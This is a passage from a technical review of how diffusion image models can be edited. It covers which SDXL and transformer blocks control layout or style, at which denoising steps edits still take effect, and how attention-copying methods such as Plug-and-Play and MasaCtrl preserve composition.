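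### Why down.2.1 looks powerful but is rarely selected

The ranking puts the features of all four blocks in a single list, so Surkov and colleagues could count how many of the selected features came from each block. Block up.0.1 supplied the most features for changes of colour, material, background and style, while up.0.0 supplied the most for changes of object, content and pose, and for adding or deleting objects. Few came from mid.0 or down.2.1. The result for down.2.1 surprised the researchers because its features had strongly changed pictures in their interactive painting tool.

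I think the surprise mostly goes away once it is clear what the count measures.

The researchers select features before they change anything, by comparing coefficients in two unedited generations. A high count therefore shows where the two generations differ most inside the outlines, but not how much those features change the picture. This evidence is correlational, although the rest of RIEBench tests features by intervention.

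Part of the reason down.2.1 ranks low may be that the paired pictures start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt, so they often share their composition. A feature for a centred animal facing the viewer would be about equally active in both and score close to zero, like the big eyes in the example. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because replacing a bunny with a pig should also change some object features at down.2.1.

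The ranking also favours features with large coefficients, and every feature direction has length one. If down.2.1 makes smaller updates than the up-path blocks, its features will therefore rank lower, however much they affect the picture. The SAE's imperfect copy was more accurate at down.2.1 than at up.0.1 but disturbed pictures more, which is some indirect evidence that down.2.1 has a strong effect per unit. A few selected features from this block could affect the picture more than dozens from elsewhere.

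A direct test would be to transfer features from one block at a time, adjust the strength until each block's edits reach the same LPIPS distance, and compare how well the results match the new description. Until someone reports such a comparison, the low count is a weak reason to avoid down.2.1. The case for avoiding mid.0 is stronger, because its features also had little effect when the researchers changed them directly.

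### Diffusion transformers

The main architectural boundary in FLUX.1 comes after the first 19 of its 57 blocks. Those 19 use separate weights for image and text tokens, while the other 38 process both as one sequence (*DifFRACT*, 2026).

Researchers have repeatedly studied the last block before that boundary, layer 18 counting from zero. Surkov and colleagues chose it for their FLUX SAE because its activations were larger than those of other layers, and because removing layers, swapping activations and simple steering all pointed to it. Shabalin and colleagues focused on it because it lies halfway through the model's parameters. According to *DiFuse* (2026), the earlier study Stable Flow bypassed individual blocks, measured how much the picture changed, and identified ten vital layers: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56.

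This is good evidence that layer 18 matters, but it reveals little about whether the layer controls layout, detail or style. Surkov and colleagues injected their features at every layer from 18 onwards, so we can't attribute the effects to layer 18 alone. Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs at four depths but steered mainly at layer 18, and did not compare what the layers do. They found that the SAE features they inspected tended to represent concrete objects, such as hats and faces. They also suggest that features in later layers have little effect unless they fit what the earlier layers have produced, which resembles the behaviour of up.0.0 in SDXL Turbo.

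*TexTailor* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare blocks across current transformers. It tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image on 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relationships. The study changed one block at a time by removing it, replacing its text input with zeros, or doubling its text input. A vision-language model then answered questions about whether the picture matched the prompt.

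Removing one of the first or last few blocks did the most damage. Removing a middle block usually did little, though there were exceptions, including the 18th block in FLUX. Zeroing a block's text input did more harm than removing the block, especially in roughly the first 20 blocks, but in late blocks it had less effect on how well the picture matched the prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that early blocks establish the picture's meaning and late blocks refine its details. Qwen-Image was more robust and was sensitive mostly in its first and last few layers.

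This resembles SDXL Turbo, but Li and colleagues also found that colour, shape and spatial relationships responded similarly across the blocks, so they used one range of blocks to strengthen all three. If transformers had a separate block for colour, as SDXL Turbo more or less does, the colour curve should have differed from the other two.

This evidence has three limitations. Removing an important block could damage the picture so badly that it fails questions about both colour and shape, which would hide the block's speciality. The small effect of removing a middle block may mean that its neighbours do similar work, in which case the experimenter would have to remove several together to see what they contribute. The text tokens in these transformers also have their own running total. Unless Li and colleagues restored it after the block they were testing, zeroing the text early would have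 affected later blocks too, exaggerating the early blocks' importance.

In *Breaking the Lock-in*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) tried to get more varied pictures from one prompt by editing activations in the early denoising steps only. They averaged the activation vectors over all image locations and shrank this average to between 20% and 50% of its size, leaving each location's deviation from the average unchanged. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, editing any block changed the structure of the picture, but other changes depended on the block. Blocks 1 to 3 mostly altered colour, block 0 often altered the size of the subject, and block 14 tended to make textures coarser.

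In this transformer, interventions near the start of the network affect colour, whereas in SDXL Turbo a block on the up path mainly controls it. The two experiments are not very comparable, because an average over the whole picture mixes many features and a language model scored the changes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an early transformer block will behave like down.2.1.

In a smaller experiment, *AttnRouter* (2026) injected attention keys and values into a 60-block image-editing transformer, testing three bands of 15 layers. Only injection in layers 30 to 45 improved both the match to the requested edit and the preservation of the source picture. Injection in layers 0 to 15 or 45 to 60 produced near-copies of the source that lacked the requested edit. The safer conclusion is that layers 30 to 45 gave the best compromise of the three bands for this method. The researchers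 go further and conclude that the result identifies the part of the network that controls structure. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the near-copies also preserved structure and layers 15 to 30 weren't tested.

### What activations encode at each depth

Other researchers have recorded activations at different depths without changing them, so their evidence is correlational.

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram added noise to real photographs, passed them through several diffusion models with an empty prompt, and trained SAEs on the activations. They compared layers mainly at a very low noise level, which corresponds to the end of generation. With photographs of pets, features at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 grouped pictures by coarse arrangement, such as dogs in side profile or animals on a blanket. Features partway along the up path separated breeds, and those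 further along responded to textures such as grass.

Consistent with this, a small classifier trained on these activations identified the breed correctly about 70% of the time from the bottleneck and 89% from the up-path layer with the clearest breed features. The order, from arrangement to identity to texture, loosely matches what Surkov and colleagues found by intervening in SDXL Turbo.

But the match depends partly on the photographs. When they showed more varied objects, including elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck had the most class-specific features, probably because overall shape is enough to tell such objects apart. Kim and colleagues also averaged the Stable Diffusion activations over all locations before training the SAEs. This discards most of the information about where things are, so the method is poorly suited to finding layout features.

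In a diffusion transformer, the study found the most breed-specific features in a middle block, number 14, with less specific ones before and after it. The classifier did as well on that block as on the best U-Net layer. But the study found no features for similar poses or photographic compositions in the earlier or later blocks, and maps of the transformer's activations showed no clear regions matching objects. The transformer may encode layout in a less localised way than the U-Net, or in a form that averaging and simple maps do not reveal.

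*Flat Features, Detailed Images?* (2026) studies detail in newer transformers. The researchers added instructions for more detail to the prompt and measured how evenly each activation's magnitude was spread over its entries. In two versions of FLUX.2, the spread became more even, and this trend was much stronger in the last 24 blocks than in the first eight. That would fit the idea that detail comes from later blocks, but the pattern across blocks varied between models, and the researchers found no consistent advantage in giving particular blocks more weight.

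## At which denoising steps can layout, style and texture still be changed?

The effect of an edit depends on the denoising step as well as the block. Tinaz and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion v1.4 at three stages of generation. They could move objects in the early steps and change the style in the middle steps, but late edits changed little except texture. Other experiments broadly support this order. The boundaries between the stages are much less certain, because the edits at each stage also used different features and strengths.

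In these experiments, the early stage runs from t = 1 to 0.6, the middle from 0.6 to 0.2, and the late from 0.2 to 0, or about 20, 20 and 10 steps of a 50-step run. The features for the three stages came from SAEs trained only at t = 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively. The researchers made all their edits at the U-Net's bottleneck because several older methods had edited images successfully there. Kwon, Jeong and Uh presented one of these methods in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022), where they argued that directions in the bottleneck's activations have recognisable meanings.

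### A rough layout at the first step

Before editing anything, Tinaz and colleagues tested how early they could predict the layout. They generated pictures for 40,000 prompts and used detection and segmentation models to name and outline the objects. If the region where a feature was active overlapped enough with an object's outline, they added the object's name to that feature's list of words.

They then generated pictures for 5,000 new prompts. At each image location, they looked up the words for the most active features and compared them with each noun in the prompt, using word vectors that place related words close together. They took the locations with the closest matches as the predicted region for that noun. They scored each prediction by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and actual regions share divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect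 prediction scores 1.

At the first step, the bottleneck features gave an average IoU of about 0.26, which is the score for two regions of equal size that share about 41% of their area. The features are therefore a rough guide to where things will be. Even this is surprising, because the network's estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable at that point.

The score would be easier to interpret next to a simple baseline. Main subjects tend to be near the middle of a picture, so a program that always marked the centre would also score above zero, but the researchers don't report its score. They also counted only nouns whose objects appeared in the finished picture, so the test measures how well the features predict where an object will be, but not whether it will appear.

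Prediction accuracy rose until the middle of the process and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the layout is mostly final by t = 0.5. Some of the levelling off may come from the scoring, since the automatic outlines were often less accurate than the late predictions. The predictions also became more specific. For one picture of a church, the region predicted at the last step left out the doors and windows, apparently because more specific features had become active there.

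The layout can be predicted from pure noise because the sampler in these experiments, DDIM, normally adds no fresh noise during denoising. The prompt and the starting noise therefore determine the whole picture unless someone intervenes. The experiment shows how much of the layout the network has computed after one pass, but only an intervention can test whether that layout is hard to change.

### Why coarse structure settles first

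*TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025), a study of a diffusion transformer, explains the order in terms of spatial frequency, citing an essay by Sander Dieleman. As noise builds up, it obscures fine detail first and broad shapes last. Generation reverses this process, so broad shapes emerge first.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a square patch of the latent is one unit brighter than its surroundings, and every cell has independent noise with a typical size of r units. Averaging over a patch w cells wide combines w² cells, which divides the noise by w. The patch then stands out from the noise by a factor of w / r:

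| Noise per cell (r) | Patch 16 cells wide | Patch 4 cells wide | Patch 1 cell wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 8 | 2 |

If a factor of 2 is enough to detect a patch, the network can detect the widest one when the noise is eight times the signal, but the single-cell patch only once the noise has fallen to half the signal. Photographs also tend to have stronger contrast at large scales than at small ones, which widens the gap.

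The same reasoning shows why a choice becomes harder to reverse. Suppose a dog can be on the left (−1) or the right (+1) of a picture, with equal probability, and the noisy latent gives a reading z of its position. If the noise in that reading has a typical size of r, then

log-odds of "right" = 2z / r²

Now suppose the reading is z = 1, and an edit acts like contrary evidence, subtracting 2 from the log-odds:

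| Noise in the reading (r) | Probability of "right" without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 13% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 99.75% |

An edit that easily determines a property of the image when the noise is high has almost no effect when the noise is low. The period in which a property goes from undecided to nearly certain is often called a critical window. Each property has its own window, and by the previous calculation, large-scale properties reach theirs sooner.

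The example suggests that moving an object should take a stronger edit at later denoising steps. Real edits don't literally add evidence, though, and a strong enough edit could override even a confident prediction by the network. We can't use the example to predict when style should settle, because turning a photograph into a cartoon changes both broad outlines and fine surfaces.

### Moving objects

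To measure control over layout, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine each of ten common objects, such as a book or a dog, to each quarter of the picture in turn. A segmentation model scored every pixel for how well it matched the object's name. They counted the edit as a success if the centre of mass of those scores fell in the intended quarter.

| Stage | Success | Strength (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 4,000 |
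| Middle | 35% | 400 |
| Late | 23% | 1,000 |

Chance is 25%, which is a good baseline because an edit that does nothing leaves the object in one quarter of the picture, and that quarter matches exactly one of the four targets. This is true even if the model places objects in some parts of the picture much more often than in others.

The early result is far above chance. The researchers regard the middle and late results as failures, which is probably right, though the middle one is harder to judge. The paper doesn't give the number of pictures, but all three percentages are consistent with 40, one for each combination of ten objects and four quarters. With 40 pictures, the middle result of 35% is 14 successes, compared with 10 expected by chance, and an edit with no effect would do at least that well about one time in ten. Some of the extra successes could also come from pictures in which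 the object never moved. In one middle-stage edit, the original book stayed in place and a tea cup in the chosen quarter became a second book, which would pull the centre of mass towards the target.

The larger problem is that the middle edits were given a tenth of the strength of the early ones. If later edits need more strength, as the dog example suggests, a fair comparison would use at least as much in the middle stage as in the early one. The comparison is not quite that uneven, because the normalisation of β depends on the SAE's coefficients, which can differ in size between stages. The researchers probably had a practical reason for the lower value, since the middle edits visibly distorted the pictures even at 400. But they don't report success rates for layout edits over a range of strengths, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the layout could no longer be changed or would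 have moved under a stronger edit.

Each stage had its own word lists, so the edited features and their number could also differ between stages. The experiment therefore shows only that, at this model's bottleneck, early edits moved objects reliably, while middle and late edits at the chosen strengths did not. It does not establish that layout is final by the middle steps.

These results also don't show when the layout settles within the early stage, because the researchers tested that stage's 20 steps (out of 50) as a whole.

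### Changing the style

To test style edits, Tinaz and colleagues chose three features from the middle of the denoising process that they associated with cartoons, beaches with sea and sand, and paintings. They added each feature across the whole picture, using 1,000 prompts. They counted an edit as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the words listed for that feature.

| Stage | Cartoon | Beach | Painting | Average success | Average CLIP gain | Average LPIPS |
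|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 77% | 58% | 73% | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 94% | 96% | 88% | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 85% | 73% | 76% | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

(The paper's text gives 78% for the early stage and 69% for the late stage. Its table has them the other way round, as here, and the results for the individual features agree with the table. The columns for beach and painting assume that the paper lists the features in the same order at every stage.)

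Edits in the middle stage scored highest on both success and CLIP gain. In the generated images, early edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Middle edits produced a cartoon look or a sandy texture while the objects stayed in place, and late edits made only small changes to texture.

The success rates overstate how well the early and late edits worked. Any rise in CLIP similarity counts as a success, so an edit unrelated to the style would succeed about half the time. The baseline for the 69% and 78% rates is therefore about 50%, not zero. The late edits succeeded 78% of the time even though the researchers saw no meaningful change of style in the pictures.

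The beach feature is also a strange choice for a test of style, since sea and sand are things in a picture. It had the highest success rate in the middle stage and the lowest in the other two, so it exaggerates the middle stage's advantage. Without it, the average success rates are 75% early, 91% in the middle and about 80% late, and the middle stage's lead over the early stage shrinks from 24 percentage points to 16.

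An average LPIPS of 0.385 is also a sizeable change. A style edit has to alter most of the picture's surface, but we can't tell from the score whether the composition suffered too. The claim that edits at the middle steps preserve the composition is based on looking at examples, and a measurement would be better. The researchers already had the tools to outline the objects before and after each edit and calculate the IoU.

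Dividing the CLIP gain by LPIPS gives a rough idea of how much of the change went towards the style. The ratio is 0.011 in the early stage, 0.055 in the middle stage and 0.053 in the late stage. Early edits changed the picture the most, but very little of that change went towards the style. Late edits were about as well directed as middle ones but much smaller.

The researchers varied the strength of the cartoon feature at every stage. In the middle stage, more strength gave a stronger cartoon look. Late edits changed only texture, even at high strengths, and early edits produced different compositions that weren't reliably cartoons. The test covered only one feature, judged by eye, but it makes strength a less likely explanation for the style results than for the layout results.

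A more serious concern is that the researchers picked the three features at t = 0.5. This favours the middle stage, because the features' nearest matches at the other stages may not represent the same style. The word lists were also vaguer at the start. Agreement among the words on each list, where 1 is perfect, was 0.588 at t = 1, 0.639 at t = 0.5 and 0.664 at t = 0.

At every step they studied, including the first, Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active across the whole picture and seemed to capture its style or setting. This partly counts against their suggestion that abstract properties such as artistic style emerge only after the early steps. At the bottleneck, the early SAEs explained more of the variance in the activations (56% to 63%) than the middle ones did (51% to 57%), so their reconstructions weren't poor by comparison. The network may have some information about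 style at the first step that these features didn't control.

### Replacing the prompt partway through

A cleaner way to study timing is to make the same change at different steps. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, did this with the prompt. They used 290 of RIEBench's prompt pairs, such as one that replaces a cat with a tiger. Stable Diffusion 1.5 started each picture from one prompt and switched to the other at a chosen step out of 50. The researchers then measured LPIPS within the edited region, compared with the picture from the original prompt alone:

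| Step of the switch | Approximate t | LPIPS (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 19 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 29 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 39 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

After a switch at step 39, nine in ten pictures changed by less than 0.04 (the 90th percentile), a barely visible difference.

The switches at steps 19 and 39 fall almost exactly on the boundaries that Tinaz and colleagues chose. Changing the prompt at the start of their middle stage could still alter a picture a good deal, but changing it at the start of their late stage did almost nothing. This makes it less likely that their late style edits failed only because of a badly chosen feature. The evidence is not conclusive, because the network may rely less on the prompt towards the end, in which case a direct edit to the activations could still work.

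The prompt-switch figures pool changes of object, colour, pose and style, so they show that the picture becomes harder to change but not which properties settle first. An early switch also gives the new prompt more steps to act, about 40 after a switch at step 9 compared with about ten after one at step 39. Some of the decline would therefore appear even if every step mattered equally, although the drop from 0.63 to 0.04 is much steeper than the drop in the number of steps.

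### Features that belong to a time

The prompt switches were part of a larger project. Yeung and colleagues wanted to train one SAE on the whole denoising process, so that they wouldn't have to match features between separate SAEs as Tinaz and colleagues did. Each feature would then stay the same feature from start to finish, with a record of when it acts.

Activations change slowly between denoising steps. In this model, a linear formula could predict about two thirds of the variance in the activations from those ten steps earlier. An SAE trained on activations from several steps, joined into one long vector, therefore uses most of its features to describe what carries over, so those features spread across many steps.

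Yeung and colleagues therefore subtracted the predictable part. They recorded the bottleneck activations at six points and kept the first set as it was. For each later set, they kept only what the formula failed to predict from the one before:

residual = activation now − prediction from the previous activation

They then trained the SAE on the first activation and the five residuals together. If something appears in the image during the third interval and remains, it shows up mainly in the third residual, because the formula predicts it in later intervals. A feature for it can therefore be specific to that interval.

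In the resulting SAE, 64% of the features had at least three fifths of their activity in a single interval, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the plain activations. The method is designed to concentrate activity this way, so the gap overstates how neatly the model's computation divides into intervals. When the researchers measured each feature by its raw change from one point to the next, without the prediction formula, the figures were 59% and 37%, respectively.

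They used the prompt switches to check the features' timing. For each switch, they took the five features that changed most and looked at when those features normally act. This identified the right interval in 60% of cases, compared with 25% by guessing. The SAE trained on plain activations got 25% because it assigned nearly every switch to the first interval.

This is good evidence that the features record when something changed. It doesn't show that adding a late feature at a late step would change the picture, and the researchers say the causal role of their features remains open. Their SAE did about as well as several alternatives in a steering test, but they edited throughout the denoising process, so the test provides no evidence about timing.

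Twenty-one percent of the features acted mainly in the last two intervals, from roughly t = 0.4 to the end, so the network still adds new information late in denoising. The researchers examined eight prominent late features, and only one had a recognisable subject, necklaces on display busts. For each of the other seven, the pictures that activated it most strongly had no object in common. Late features may mostly handle fine detail, or they may just be hard to interpret.

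Yeung and colleagues also noticed that the steps fall into two groups. Activations from the first 10 to 15 steps resembled one another, while those from the much longer remainder differed from one another mainly in size. The boundary falls between t = 0.8 and t = 0.7, inside the early stage defined by Tinaz and colleagues. If the layout settles around then, objects can be moved during only part of that stage. Editing in shorter intervals would test this.

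### Short windows in SDXL

Surkov and colleagues edited in short intervals, using the SDXL base model with 25 steps. They added a tiger-texture feature to a pirate's face and to a cat, except for its ears. In one series, they edited for only five steps at a time (steps 0 to 5, 5 to 10, and so on). In another, they started at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 and continued to the end. They repeated this with features from other blocks.

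Edits that covered the whole process changed the pictures a great deal, and those that started later preserved more of the original. When edits were limited to five-step windows, the steps at which they worked depended on the block. Features from up.0.1, which mainly affects colour and texture, began to work later than features from down.2.1, which affects composition.

This design avoids two weaknesses of the experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Each feature is the same direction at every step, so features don't have to be matched across steps by their labels, and every edit lasts five steps. However, the evidence is a set of illustrations, without success rates or LPIPS scores for each window. It supports the order in which the two blocks take effect, but doesn't give a reliable step at which either one starts or stops working.

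Surkov and colleagues applied an SAE trained on SDXL Turbo's one-step process to the many-step process and found that the set of active features changed little after the first few steps. This could mean that the picture's content settles quickly. But an SAE trained only on one-step generation may lack features for what a many-step model does late, so it could miss some of the later changes.

If the steps at which an edit works depend on the block, the timings from Stable Diffusion v1.4 strictly apply only to its bottleneck. Tinaz and colleagues made no edits on the up path, where SDXL's colour and texture features are found, and their late style edits might have worked better there. An early edit at a texture block may also do little, because the network has not yet formed the surface that the texture belongs to. An experiment could separate the effects of block and timing by editing each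 of several blocks in each of several windows of steps, with the strength adjusted to reach the same LPIPS every time.

The results agree that adding a style feature from the first step is likely to change the composition too, even if the feature has nothing to do with layout. Someone who wants to keep the composition can start the edit later and accept a weaker effect.

### Diffusion transformers

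Tinaz and colleagues expect other models, including diffusion transformers, to behave similarly. They argue that the task of removing noise shapes what a model learns more than its architecture does. The calculation about coarse and fine structure partly supports this, because it depends on the noise, not the network. But it applies only to what the network can detect at each noise level, and does not show which features a given edit would control.

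Huang and colleagues provide some evidence from PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with 28 blocks. They gave the SAE the current timestep as an extra input so that it could rescale the activations differently at each step. This slightly reduced its mean squared reconstruction error on new data, from 0.0126 to 0.0102. The activations changed most at the step where the outlines of objects formed.

They take this as support for the idea that generation moves from coarse to fine, with early edits helping to set the overall direction and later edits refining details. The jump is only correlational evidence. They also edited pictures, for example by removing Rococo decoration from a building or making a boy look older, but didn't compare success rates at different steps. Their results are consistent with the order found in U-Nets but don't test it directly.

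Yeung and colleagues repeated their switching test on DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates a picture from a class label instead of a prompt. They changed the label at one of three points. The five most informative features identified the point in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for an SAE modelled on the one by Huang and colleagues, and 33% by chance. A transformer's activations therefore also contain information about when the label changed. But the researchers didn't report how much the pictures changed after each switch, which someone planning an edit would need to know.

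The experiments on newer transformers described in earlier sections are not much help with timing either. Surkov and colleagues did not divide their FLUX.1 injections by step. The study of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that shrank the average activation did not test the same edits at later steps. Shabalin and colleagues avoided artefacts in FLUX.1 by leaving out the last two steps, which suggests that those steps are a bad time for that kind of edit, but the artefacts may only reflect the larger total change from editing more steps.

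Anyone who applies the U-Net timings to one of these models should also compare noise levels instead of step numbers. Many newer transformers use flow matching, in which the latent is a direct mixture:

latent = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

The noise is then 1.5 times as strong as the picture at t = 0.6 and a quarter as strong at t = 0.2. Stable Diffusion v1.4 mixes in noise on a different schedule, so the same t gives a different amount of noise. Samplers can also space their steps unevenly. An editing window of "the first 20 of 50 steps" could therefore cover a very different part of the denoising process in another model.

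### When there is only one step

Earlier research found that many-step models form layout first, then content, and finally material and style over successive denoising steps. Surkov and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary hypothesis, that a similar order appears across the blocks of SDXL Turbo, a one-step model. Its blocks go from composition (down.2.1) through detail (up.0.0) to colour and texture (up.0.1).

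The order across blocks resembles the order across steps, but may not be a replacement for it. The blocks of the SDXL base model, from which SDXL Turbo got its starting weights, probably already had these different roles, and the base model's features also take effect at different steps. If so, a many-step model has both kinds of order, and training it to work in one step removes only the order across steps. In a one-step model, choosing an earlier block is the nearest available substitute for choosing an earlier step.

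## How does copying features from one generation into another keep the layout?

Choosing the right block and step limits what an added feature can change, but it doesn't hold the rest of the picture in place. People who edit images often want the same street under snow, or the same horse made of metal. A common method is to generate the picture twice. The source generation uses the old prompt, and the experimenter stores some of its activations. The second generation uses the new prompt, and the stored activations overwrite its own at chosen layers and steps.

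Image-editing researchers call this "feature injection", and by "features" they mean whole activations rather than single directions. "Feature transfer" is a less confusing name, because the method replaces activations instead of adding to them. The best-known methods are Prompt-to-Prompt, Plug-and-Play and MasaCtrl, all designed for U-Nets in 2022 and 2023. They differ mainly in which part of the attention calculation they copy.

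### Attention weights and values

Self-attention mixes values in the same way as cross-attention, but the keys and values come from the image locations instead of the prompt. The weights for each location sum to 1:

output at location i = sum over all j of weight(i, j) × value(j)

Suppose a row of three locations shows a brown dog on the left and in the middle, and grass on the right. In the source generation, each dog location gives a weight of 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to the other dog location, while the grass location gives all its weight to itself. The new prompt is for a white dog. Partway through the new generation, the values for "white dog" are 1 on the left, 0.2 in the middle and 0 on the right, so the dog is shrinking. Copying in the source's weights changes the left and middle values to (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6 and leaves the right at 0. The dog covers two locations again, but it is white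 because the values come from the new generation.

The weights record only which locations belong together. If the new values were 0, 0.2 and 1, the same weights would give 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and the dog would end up on the right. Keeping the dog in place therefore requires copying something that also identifies what each region contains.

Copying the keys and values but not the queries has roughly the opposite effect. Suppose the new generation places the dog in the middle and on the right. The queries there match the source's dog keys and retrieve the source's brown values, so the dog moves but stays brown.

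### Prompt-to-Prompt

Prompt-to-Prompt copies the cross-attention weights from the source generation into the new one, from the first step until a step the user chooses. These weights form a map for each word, showing how strongly each location draws on it. If the prompt changes from "bunny" to "pig", the method uses the source's map for "bunny" as the map for "pig", so the new word affects the same locations as the old one. *Dual-Channel Attention Guidance for Training-Free Image Editing Control in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the purpose as preserving the spatial layout.

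The method needs two prompts that match word for word, and it preserves the layout only as precisely as words can specify it. Tumanyan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation* that the method sometimes changed the number of ducks in a picture or the shape of a mouse. They say this happens because a word's map covers an object's rough region, but nothing fixes parts that the prompt doesn't mention.

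### Plug-and-Play as an algorithm

Tumanyan and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion v1.4's activations for 20 pictures of human-like figures in different styles, to find activations that fix the layout more precisely. At the coarsest layer of the decoder (the U-Net's up path), the activations mainly separated the figure from the background. At layer 4, legs, torsos and heads each had similar activations in every picture. Deeper layers increasingly captured fine detail.

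Their method therefore copies the layer-4 features, which identify the regions, and the self-attention weights, which keep their outlines. With the default thresholds, a 50-step edit works like this:

1. Find the source picture's starting noise. For a real photograph, this means running the DDIM sampler in reverse, from picture to noise.
2. Start the new generation from the same noise.
3. At each step, run the network on the source and record its layer-4 features and self-attention weights.
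4. In steps 1 to 25, run the network with the new prompt and overwrite both the features and the weights.
5. In steps 26 to 40, overwrite only the layer-4 features.
6. In steps 41 to 50, copy nothing, then decode the result.

The printed algorithm copies while t is greater than the threshold. If t counts down from 50, a threshold of 40 would stop the feature copying after ten steps. The researchers' later code, *pnp-diffusers* (2023), clarifies the intended duration. It copies features in the first 80% of steps and self-attention queries and keys in the first 50%. The code also limits the attention copying to decoder layers 4 to 11, although the paper says it covers all decoder layers.

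The code overwrites activations in both guidance passes. Editing both passes hid the tiger texture in SDXL, but it makes sense for preserving a layout because both passes then share the source's structure, so guidance mostly amplifies the new prompt's other effects.

The shared starting noise matters too. Tumanyan and colleagues generated 100 pictures, one for each combination of ten prompts and ten starting noises. At the first step, the activations on the down path varied much more between noises than between prompts. They conclude that features copied onto the up path fit the rest of the network only if both generations start from the same noise.

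They then tested the method with one of its two kinds of copying left out. These are the results for source pictures that the model had generated itself:

| Version | Structure distance | CLIP similarity to new prompt | LPIPS from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.048 | 0.289 | 0.542 |
| Without layer-4 features | 0.084 | 0.297 | 0.633 |
| Without self-attention weights | 0.090 | 0.295 | 0.657 |

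Structure distance uses an image model called DINO to measure how similar the patches within each picture are to one another, then compares those patterns between pictures. A change of colour should therefore affect it less than a change of shape. Removing either kind of copying nearly doubled the distance, so both help to preserve structure. The full method lowered CLIP similarity, which measures how well the picture matches the new prompt, by less than 0.01.

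The researchers also report a lower structure distance for Plug-and-Play than for Prompt-to-Prompt, even when Prompt-to-Prompt copied its maps at every step. That comparison probably favours Plug-and-Play somewhat, because the self-attention weights it copies describe similarities between locations, which is close to what the score measures. The extra ducks are more convincing evidence, since anyone can count them.

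### MasaCtrl

Plug-and-Play preserves the pose along with the rest of the layout, so it is a poor choice for making a sitting dog run. *MasaCtrl* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is designed to change the pose but keep the same dog. It keeps the new generation's self-attention queries and replaces the keys and values with the source's. With 50 steps in Stable Diffusion v1.4, it does this from about step 5 to the end, in the last six of the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers.

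The delay gives the new prompt time to establish a rough layout. The layout can still change after four steps, because the new queries determine where the source's content goes and the earlier layers run without copying at every step.

If the object and its background look alike, the queries can retrieve content from the wrong one. Cao and colleagues reduce this confusion with masks made from the cross-attention maps, so that the new object draws only on the source object and the new background only on the source background. Copying also can't supply content that the source doesn't contain. In one failure, the new pose showed a palm that was hidden in the source, and the palm came out with artefacts.

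The settings of the U-Net methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it copies | When, out of 50 steps | What it keeps | What it frees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt | Cross-attention weights | From the start to a chosen step | Rough object positions | Appearance and finer shapes |
| Plug-and-Play | Layer-4 features and self-attention weights | Steps 1–40 and 1–25 | Layout, pose and shape | Colour, material and style |
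| MasaCtrl | Self-attention keys and values | About step 5 to the end | Appearance and identity | Layout and pose |

### Stopping too soon or too late

For Plug-and-Play, the main risk of stopping the copying early is that the layout drifts. Leaving out one kind of copying entirely is the extreme case, and the structure distances above show how much less of the layout is kept. In the instructions for the original code, Geyer (2023) warns that a higher feature threshold, which copies features for more steps, preserves structure better but can leak details of the source, and recommends copying for about 80% of the steps.

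These thresholds fit the timings from the previous section. The attention copying stops at about t = 0.5, when Tinaz and colleagues judged the layout mostly final, and the feature copying stops at about t = 0.2, where their late stage begins. This is only rough support, because Tumanyan and colleagues chose their defaults to give good pictures, not to measure when the layout settles. They also found that stopping both kinds of copying at step 25 worked better for silhouettes and other pictures without texture.

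Their most detailed evidence on leakage compares layers rather than steps. Copying features at layer 4 alone did not preserve the structure. Copying them at layers 4 to 11 did, but the new figure took on the red of the source's T-shirt and the blue of its jeans. Copying self-attention weights in place of the deeper features kept the structure and reduced the leakage. When they copied only the weights, the shapes no longer lined up with the source, as in the three-location example.

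MasaCtrl's output depends heavily on when copying starts. Cao and colleagues found that copying from the first steps produced a near-duplicate of the source and ignored the new layout. Starting a little later combined the new layout with the source's content, and starting much later lost that content. When they added a separate guide that imposed the new pose from the beginning, they could start copying at step 2. This supports their explanation that the new layout needs to take shape before copying starts, though all the evidence comes from a set of illustrations.

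### Successors for diffusion transformers

A diffusion transformer has no decoder layer 4 to copy from. *ReFlex* (2025) tested copying attention in different ranges of FLUX's 57 layers and found that layers 20 to 45 gave the best balance between keeping the structure and allowing the edit. Stopping at layer 35 weakened the structure, and continuing to layer 55 restricted the edit. Choosing how many steps to copy involves the same trade-off.

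*Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) adapts Prompt-to-Prompt to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, replacing attention during the first 20% of steps. It also blends the source back in outside the edited region until halfway through the process, using masks from the five transformer blocks with the clearest attention maps. This adds little time. An edit with FLUX.1-dev took 55.9 seconds, compared with 53.7 for generating the two pictures together without editing.

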